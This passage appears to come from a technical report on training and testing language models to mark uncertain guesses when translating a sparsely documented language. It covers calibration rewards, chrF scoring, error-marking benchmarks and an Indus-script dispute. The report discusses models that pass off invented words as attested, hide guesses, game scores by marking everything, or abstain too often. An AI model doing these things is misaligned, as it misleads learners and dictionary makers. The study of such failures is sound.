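The first term rewards correctness. The second subtracts the squared confidence error, as in the Brier score.

Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right. Its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

The last line is largest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Here is the average reward when that chance is 0.3:

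| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 |

The ordinary reward would average 0.3 in every row, because it ignores confidence.

An honest model scores *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other penalties for bad confidence also fail. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score zero.

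RLCR does not teach a model to leave blanks. If a guess at *orsel* has a 5% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, it receives an average reward of 0.0025, slightly above zero. A tool that uses RLCR therefore needs a separate threshold for deciding which guesses to show.

### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of the examples, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

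| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests | AUROC on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward made the stated confidence useful for this, with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty cut its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

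Calibration error was still seven times higher on the other tests than on the familiar kind of question. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. An equivalent error in Velmari would be giving 60% confidence to each of two words for "willow" when the language has only one.

Several studies from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that models trained with RLCR still tend to state only a few confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, trains the confidence estimate directly instead of rewarding a number that the model writes as text. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in the study's tests on mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that training can only reward confidence values that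 the model produces. If a model never states 5%, it never learns that 5% would be a good figure for *orsel*.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers instead of a stated confidence number. The model answers each question several times, and the reward is higher for right answers that agree with the others and for wrong answers that differ from them. After this training, five different words for "willow" in five attempts would be a clearer sign that the model was guessing.

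These studies give little guidance on multilingual use, and no published work seems to have tested calibration rewards across many languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies a common form of reinforcement learning and finds that gains from training in one language largely carry over to others, but less well to Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helps more. Swahili and Telugu are far better documented than Velmari would be.

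### Learning to use a dictionary and grammar

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use reference materials to translate a language it has never seen. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave two small models prompts containing a description of a language, two dictionary entries for each word, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar. They trained the models on four varieties of Romansh, spoken in Switzerland, and seven languages with openly licensed grammar books, including Ulwa, spoken in Papua New Guinea.

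The model reasoned step by step and then translated the sentence. The reward was the translation's *chrF* score, which measures how many short sequences of letters the translation shares with a human one. An answer with no readable translation received a reward of zero.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate the correct translations (supervised learning). They then tested the models on translation from English into five languages absent from the training data: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

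| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Supervised learning | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Supervised learning worked better for the languages the model had trained on but made it worse at using reference materials for new ones. Reinforcement learning improved the scores in all five unseen languages. For English-to-Kalamang translation, training and testing without the dictionary cut the score from 0.35 to 0.26, and leaving out the example sentences cut it to 0.27. Leaving out the grammar passages made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that models learn more from a grammar book's examples than from its explanations.

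The reward did not encourage models to mark their guesses. A model that declined to translate a sentence earned zero, while an invented word could earn points if it shared a few letters with the correct one. The reward also didn't depend on the reasoning, so a model could write in its reasoning that it had found no word for "willow" and then print *orsel* without marking it as a guess.

For most languages other than Kalamang and Romansh, the researchers had too few dictionary entries, so they used a language model to write more from example sentences and grammar books. They presented these entries in training the same way as real ones. This may be acceptable for an experiment on learning, but a tool that marks guesses should not treat a model-written entry as attested. The absolute scores on the unseen languages were also low, and no speakers judged the translations.

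### A proposal: withholding dictionary entries

A developer could combine the two methods by removing information from a record and rewarding the model for marking the gap. This proposal is untested. In the closest precedent discussed here, Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs.

Suppose the Velmari dictionary lists *miron* ("goat"), and one of the stories contains its plural, *mironti*. The developer asks the model to translate "goats" into Velmari several times, each time giving it a different part of the record.

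| What the model sees | Best output |
|---|---|
| Dictionary entry, plural rule and the story | *mironti*, attested |
| Dictionary entry and plural rule | °*mironti*, inferred, with a confidence figure |
| Dictionary entry only | *miron*, with a note that no plural form is on record |
| Plural rule only | [goats], no word found |

The training would work like this:

1. Choose a word with a known translation and gather everything in the record that supports it.
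2. Remove some of that support, including other sentences that contain the word.
3. Have a program work out the correct label from what is left.
4. Ask the model for a translation, a label and a confidence figure for each guess.
5. Give one point for the correct label, and score each guess with the RLCR formula, using the withheld form as the answer.

To discourage poor guesses, the developer could subtract a fixed penalty *k* from the reward for every inferred or invented word. An honest guess receives *p*² − *k* for its content and a blank receives zero, so guessing is better than leaving a blank only when *p* is greater than the square root of *k*. A penalty of 0.25 sets the threshold at 50%. The penalty does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

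Labels based on the record differ from those in much existing work on abstention. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for example, calls a question "unknown" if the model answered it wrongly before training. A lucky guess at "goat" would count as known under that definition, but this proposal would still label it as invented because nothing the model saw supports it.

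The model might also reproduce a withheld word from its earlier training data. To prevent this, the developer could disguise the language with a cipher, as Zhang and colleagues did, or invent a new language. Disguising Spanish or Turkish would provide thousands of examples that are easy to check, though their dictionaries are much tidier than a missionary's wordlist.

Withheld entries are also easier to guess than real gaps in one respect, because they are words that someone thought to record. A model may have a better chance of guessing "goat" than the name of a local tree. A model that learns its confidence from withheld entries could therefore be overconfident about words like *orsel*. Testing it separately on the rarest recorded words would give some idea of how overconfident it is.

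### Hedging everything

A model rewarded for saying "I don't know" may say it too often. In experiments on mathematics and other questions, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the reward controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

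The same reward may have different effects in different languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Adapting a model to a language seemed to make it abstain more often, both correctly on unsolvable problems and wrongly on solvable ones. A prompt warning that some problems might be unsolvable also increased abstention in every model.

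Training on withheld entries should include plenty of examples with complete records, where the right answer is an attested word with no mark. If every example had a gap, the model could earn the points for labelling by marking everything, and readers would soon ignore the marks.

### Marks that do not carry over

A model may learn to mark guesses in English but not in Velmari. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning often fails to carry over to new subjects, and that later tuning can weaken it. In the mathematics study, Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on almost no Greek, abstained much better in English than in French or Greek.

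Training examples in languages closer to the target language may help. Kyriakou and colleagues found that their confidence probes worked best on languages closely related to the training language and written in the same script. The probes ranked answers worst in Japanese, the most distant language tested. English examples alone are therefore a poor way to train a model that will work with many language families. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that even a small amount of multilingual data improves transfer.

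The form of the task may matter as much as the language. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions doesn't train it to mark one word in a sentence as a guess. The withheld-entry exercises would train that skill, and testing the model on languages left out of the training would show whether the skill carries over to them.

### Consent and labour

For data, Šnajdr and colleagues used grammar books under licences that permit reuse, and Romansh organisations contributed dictionary data. An open licence settles the copyright, but it does not show that the speakers quoted in a grammar agreed to have AI models trained on their words, a use many of them could not have foreseen. Under the June 2026 statement's approach to consent, a developer would need to ask the community for consent, and ask again as the project changed.

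Withholding dictionary entries saves speakers some work, because the hidden entries supply the correct answers. A speaker would need more than 33 hours to check the 2,000 answers behind each of Datta and colleagues' classifiers, at one minute per answer. If a language has a few elderly speakers, those hours might be better spent recording stories or teaching, and the developer should pay for them in any case.

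Speakers would still have to check whether the trained model's inferred forms are right and whether its labels make sense to learners. For example, if the dictionary lists only *miron* for "goat" but people also use another word, the training would penalise a correct answer.

A community could also keep its dictionary out of the training data. If the skill of marking gaps transfers to unseen languages, a developer could train a model on disguised major languages and on languages whose communities have agreed, and the Velmari community could supply its dictionary only when someone uses the tool. The models in Šnajdr and colleagues' study were small enough to run on a good personal computer, so the dictionary need not go to an outside company. The community could then correct or withdraw an entry by editing a file, which is much harder to do after a model has been trained on the entry.

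## Measuring whether guesses are marked honestly

Developers training a model to mark its guesses and teachers choosing between models need to know whether the marks are in the right places. The usual translation scores do not measure this, and one of the most common can be higher for an invented word than for a blank.

### Why translation scores favour guessing

Researchers often score translations with *chrF*, the measure that Šnajdr and colleagues used as a reward. It compares a translation with a human one, the *reference*. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes it as a common choice for low-resource languages and applies it to Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of Brazil. The calculation has three steps:

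1. List every sequence of one to six letters in the translation and in the reference.
2. For each length, find the share of the translation's sequences that are also in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences that are also in the translation. Average each share over the six lengths to get P (precision) and R (recall).
3. Combine the two averages. With the usual settings, which *Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) sets out, the formula is:

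chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

These settings give recall more weight than precision, so leaving something out usually costs more than adding something wrong.

Suppose a speaker supplies the real Velmari word for "willow", *orvan*, and the reference becomes *Sona tiru kelamti ba orvan*. The table shows the scores of five translations that differ only in the last word. The calculation ignores spaces, as the standard software does.

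| Last word | What it is | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| *orvan* | The right word | 1.00 |
| *orsel* | An invented word that starts with the same two letters | 0.84 |
| (blank) | An honest gap | 0.78 |
| *timek* | An invented word with no letters in common | 0.74 |
| [willow] | An honest gap with the English word | 0.73 |

*Orsel* scores higher than the blank because of its first two letters. Not every wrong guess does, and *timek* doesn't, but both invented words score higher than the English word in brackets, even though the English word is more useful than a blank or an invented word when the model has no answer. A developer who chose the model with the best chrF would choose the one that prints *orsel*.

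Marks in the sentence also lower the score, because the software counts a degree sign or a question mark as a wrong character. A tester can delete the marks first, but then the score is the same whether or not the model marked its guesses. Some tests would also ignore guesses listed in notes under the sentence. In its experiments on Kalamang, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) scores only the first line of each answer, which is sensible for measuring translation because it keeps a chatbot's explanations from affecting the result.

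chrF is still useful for comparing the translations themselves. It suits languages with long words made of many parts better than scores that count whole words, according to *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), although spelling affects it. Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, has many doubled letters, which may inflate its scores. A tester who wants to know about the marks needs a separate measure.

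### Two questions about the marks

A model can fail to mark a word that has no source or is wrong. A tester finds unsourced words by searching the language's records, and wrong words by asking someone who knows the language.

Suppose a model writes 100 words of Velmari. Sixty are attested and correct. The other 40 are guesses, of which 25 are right and 15 are wrong. The model marks 20 of the guesses, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. The table compares this model with three others that write the same words but mark them differently.

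| | This model | Marks every guess | Marks every word | Marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses marked | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Errors marked | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Marks that fall on guesses | 100% | 100% | 40% | No marks |
| Marks that fall on errors | 60% | 38% | 15% | No marks |
| Errors among unmarked words | 3 of 80 | 0 of 60 | No unmarked words | 15 of 100 |

The first model is fairly good at finding its errors. It caught 12 with its 20 marks, and would have caught seven or eight on average if it had placed them at random among the 40 guesses. A teacher who used only the unmarked words would have three errors in a lesson of 80 words.

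A lexicographer would be less happy with it, because it left 20 guesses unmarked. Seventeen of them are right, but all 20 would appear in the dictionary as documented words, and a later linguist might use them as evidence for the rule the model used to produce them. For a dictionary, the model that marks every guess is better, even though most of the words it marks are correct.

Marking every word also catches every error, so a tester who reported only the share of errors marked would give it a perfect score. It is useless, though, because it doesn't show a reader which words to check. Only the two rows about where the marks fall reveal this problem.

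In this example all the attested words are correct, but real records contain mistakes. If the model copies Lawson's "otter" for the Tuscarora word for beaver and cites Lawson, the word is honestly labelled but still wrong. Testers should count such errors separately.

### Benchmarks that score marked text

The best-known test of marked errors is Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which systems had to find the invented parts of chatbots' answers. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43 teams made 2,618 submissions. One team's paper, *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), lists the 14 languages: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. None of them is sparsely documented. Even Basque, which probably has the fewest speakers, has large dictionaries and its own language academy.

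Several people marked each answer. A stretch of text has a "hard" label if more than half of them marked it and a "soft" label if at least one did, as another team explains in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). For the hard labels, the score is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = characters marked by both the system and the people / characters marked by either

For the soft labels, the organisers check whether a system gives higher probabilities to the text that more people marked. This second score would suit a tool that attaches a confidence figure to each word.

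In the Velmari example, the first model marks 12 of the wrong words, and 23 words are either marked or wrong. If all the words are equally long, its IoU is 12/23, or 0.52. The model that marks every guess scores only 15/40, or 0.38, because IoU counts each mark on a correct guess as a mistake. IoU therefore measures error detection fairly but is a bad measure of honesty about sources. Training a model to do well on Mu-SHROOM might teach it to stop marking guesses such as *kelamti*.

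Other benchmarks come closer in some respects. *SiniticMTError* (2025) contains translations into Sinitic languages, including Cantonese, with their errors marked, and measures the share of a model's marks that fall on real errors. On that measure alone, a model could score 100% by marking a single word that it was sure was wrong. *SSA-COMET* (2025) covers under-resourced African languages and has people and models mark mistranslations and "additions", which have no counterpart in the original. *Orsel* would presumably count as a mistranslation, as would real words used wrongly. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) includes Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu, but requires one yes-or-no judgement on a whole text.

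The correct answers in all these tests depend on people agreeing about where an error is, but people often disagree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human marking of the same translations. Agreement on the marked text had an F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 would be perfect, and agreement between people and four language models was between 0.39 and 0.44. Agreement was much lower for rarer kinds of error. Marking free text is hard partly because it requires deciding where an error begins and ends, so a test for a small language would do better to split the sentence into words beforehand and ask about each one.

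### How much a model answers and how much it gets wrong

A model can also leave gaps blank when it is unsure, which should reduce its mistakes, and it can avoid mistakes entirely by leaving every gap blank. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many gaps the model filled.

Suppose the first model ranks its 40 guesses by confidence and offers only the top 10, 20 or 30. The last two columns score those guesses using the earlier rule for deciding whether to fill a gap. Each right guess earns one point, and each wrong guess loses four points or one, depending on the column.

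| Guesses offered | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 4 | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | −10 | 14 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | −35 | 10 |

The model should stop after 10 or 20 guesses if errors would do a lot of harm, and go on to 20 or 30 if readers can catch most errors themselves. No single model is best for both uses, because one that ranks its first ten guesses perfectly may rank the rest poorly.

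To compare two models fairly, a tester can fix either the error rate or the number of answers. Grimbly fixed the error rate and measured how many questions each model could still answer. A tester can also have both models fill the same number of gaps and count the mistakes. A company's claim of "only 5% errors" is incomplete unless it also reports how often its model declined to answer.

### Hiding entries whose answers are known

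The tester usually doesn't know the right answer for a real gap in the records, but can hide recorded words and test the model on those. The same exercise could also be used to train a model, as long as training and testing use different words.

A good version of this test prompts the model for every word twice, once with the word's dictionary entry (for example, *miron*, "goat") and once without it. An honest model should leave the word unmarked when the prompt includes the entry, and mark its guess or leave a blank when it doesn't.

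| With the entry | Without the entry | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | Mark or blank | The mark depends on the evidence |
| No mark | No mark | The model hides its guesses |
| Mark | Mark | The model marks the word regardless |
| Mark | No mark | The marks are unrelated to the evidence |

The score is the share of words in the first row. A model that marks everything or marks nothing gets zero, so the score is harder to game than any of the percentages above.

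The tester can vary which material is hidden. Hiding the page on plurals should change *kelamti* from an inferred word to an invented one. Hiding one of an entry's two meanings tests the problem with *ba*, a documented form used in an undocumented way.

The main danger is that the materials still contain evidence of a hidden word. If the tester hides *miron* but leaves *mironti* in one of the stories, the model can legitimately work out the word from that form, and the tester will wrongly count the missing guess mark as a failure. The tester therefore has to hide all the forms of a word together. The model may also remember a word from its training. The tester can find some of these cases by asking for each word without supplying any materials, but words that a community has recorded since the model's release are safer. The community would have to agree to that use, and sending the words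 to a commercial chatbot discloses them to the company.

### Controls in which a sound method should fail

A test can also remove all the evidence and check that the results no longer hold. Shuffled translations and enciphered text were used this way for grammar questions. A dispute over the Indus script in late 2026 shows why such controls matter when nobody knows the right answer.

The Indus civilisation flourished about 4,000 years ago in what are now Pakistan and north-west India. Its people left several thousand inscriptions, typically about five signs long. Nobody knows what language they spoke, there is no bilingual text, and some scholars doubt that the signs record a language at all. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions.

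National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) describes a preprint in which Raj assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. The AI worked out what each sign might depict, such as a fish, and translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. Claude then judged that the Tamil names fitted the seals best. The preprint claims readings for 150 signs, which make up 86% of the legible ones. As a control, Raj and his collaborator scrambled the signs and tested each language again, reasoning that a real pattern should disappear.

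Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that someone could get the desired result by choosing names that are easy to picture. He ran Japanese through the same code and also got a "reading" of a seal. He concluded that nobody had deciphered the script. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who has worked on the inscriptions since 2009, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods without considering them, but that the work needs rigour and peer review.

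The Japanese reading is a serious problem, because Japanese is not a plausible language for the Indus cities. If the code can produce a reading in Japanese, a reading in Tamil is weak evidence for Tamil. But Raj claims that Tamil fits *best*, and a Japanese reading of a seal does not show that Japanese fits the whole collection equally well. A fairer test would run several implausible languages over all the seals, using name lists of equal length and rules for choosing names that were fixed in advance. If Tamil still won by a wide margin, Garlapati's objection would be much weaker.

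The scrambled seals are a weaker control than they appear, because scrambling also destroys the regular order of many things that are not language, such as a seal that always gives a god, then an office, then a quantity of goods. For *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, Raghavendra (2026) built an artificial system of this kind, called SIGIL. Its 3,000 texts record offices and goods, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. A program then looked for a key that would turn the signs into letters and the texts into dictionary words.

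| Share of texts the program could "read" | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts, with the best key | 83% | 88% | 68% |
| Texts hidden while it looked for a key | 74% | 61% | 44% |
| With random keys | 6.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

The program "read" most of a non-language in three different languages. Testing it on hidden texts did not fully expose the problem, because it could read 93% of them when Raghavendra allowed looser spelling and grammar rules for Sanskrit. Repeating the search on different samples of the texts gave the clearest warning, as six keys could each read more than 93% of the collection but agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values.

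This experiment came before Raj's announcement and tested a method modelled on an earlier claim to have read the script as Sanskrit. It does not refute Raj, because it matched signs to letters and he matches them to words. But Raghavendra does give a standard for Raj to meet, arguing that a decipherment becomes persuasive when its author commits to the sign values before testing them, reads new inscriptions, gets the same values from different samples, and predicts facts that archaeologists can check.

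Velmari is a much easier case, since people know what most of its recorded words mean. But a tool that glosses the unexplained words in its stories faces a small version of the same problem, and similar controls would work:

- **Nonsense words.** Put a few made-up words with Velmari spelling into a story. An honest tool should report that it found nothing for them.
- **The wrong dictionary.** Replace the Velmari dictionary with one of the same size from an unrelated language. If the tool still finds "sources" for six words in 100, about six of the sources it finds in the real dictionary may be coincidences.
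- **Repeated samples.** Give the tool different parts of the record and see whether it glosses *mu*, the unexplained word in one of the stories, the same way each time. Agreement doesn't prove that the gloss is right, but disagreement shows that it is a guess.

### Speakers as judges

Controls can expose a bad method, but someone who knows Velmari has to decide whether *kelamti* is what people say. In the June 2026 statement, companies are asked how they know their reviewers have the authority to verify a community's language. A tester should therefore ask the community to choose the judges before anyone writes the questions.

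As when a researcher confirms an inferred form, the judges should answer an open question before they see the model's version. The version they then see should have no marks or confidence figures, since a speaker who sees "90%" may be reluctant to disagree. "Right" and "wrong" are too few choices. These would be more useful:

- I say this.
- Other people say this. (Who, and where?)
- I don't know this word.
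- This is wrong, and I would say something else.

The third answer is not evidence of an error, because Tuscarora speakers no longer knew several words that Lawson had almost certainly recorded correctly. Testers should report words that get this answer as undecided, since counting them as either right or wrong would distort the model's score.

Judges can also disagree because they speak different dialects. If a woman from upriver accepts *kelamti* and a man from the coast says *kelamu*, both are probably right about their own speech. A majority vote, which Mu-SHROOM uses for its hard labels, would record one dialect's form as a mistake. The question should name the variety that the user asked for, and the results should give each judge's variety beside the answer. Judges also apply different standards, whatever their dialect. Four evaluators differed widely over how many of the Dinka translations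 had critical errors.

Velmari has only 900 recorded words, so judges will accept some words that appear in no dictionary. Such a word is not an error, but the model should still have marked it as a guess, because no available source supports it. This is one reason to assess whether a word is correct separately from whether it was marked.

If two judges each spend two minutes per word, 100 words take nearly seven hours of their combined time, not counting discussion. They should receive professional rates for all of that time, including time spent on words they can't decide, and their pay must not depend on how well the model does. Many elders have already had to correct gibberish that outsiders presented as their language, so the tester should either tell the judges beforehand that some words are deliberately made up or leave those words out of the judges' part of the test.

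### How many words to check

Suppose the judges check 50 unmarked words and find that 10 are wrong. The error rate in the sample is 20%, but another 50 words would probably give a different figure. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The *Wilson interval*, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

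In this formula, p is the rate in the sample, n is the number of words and z is 1.96. For 10 errors in 50 words, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The true rate could be anywhere from one word in nine to one in three, and a teacher might accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

| Result | Rate in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 50 unmarked words | 20% | 11% to 33% |
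| 100 errors in 500 unmarked words | 20% | 17% to 24% |
| No errors in 50 unmarked words | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 3 errors in 80 unmarked words | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| 12 of 15 errors marked | 80% | 55% to 93% |

The last two rows come from the 100-word example. The claim that the model marks 80% of its errors is based on only 15 errors, although the test looks fairly large.

These intervals are often too narrow for real tests, because the formula is valid only if each word is a separate piece of evidence. Ten forms of one verb may all be wrong for the same reason. Fifty words with different roots, taken from 50 sentences, are a better sample than 50 words from one story.

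Small samples are even worse for ranking models. Suppose one model makes 10 errors in 50 words and another makes 15 on the same words. If the second made all of the first one's errors and five more, they differ on only five words. The first model got all five right, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about once in 16 attempts. That result alone is not enough evidence for choosing a model for a school. The judges' next few hours would be better spent on the kinds of word where the two models differ, such as irregular plurals, than on another 50 ordinary words.
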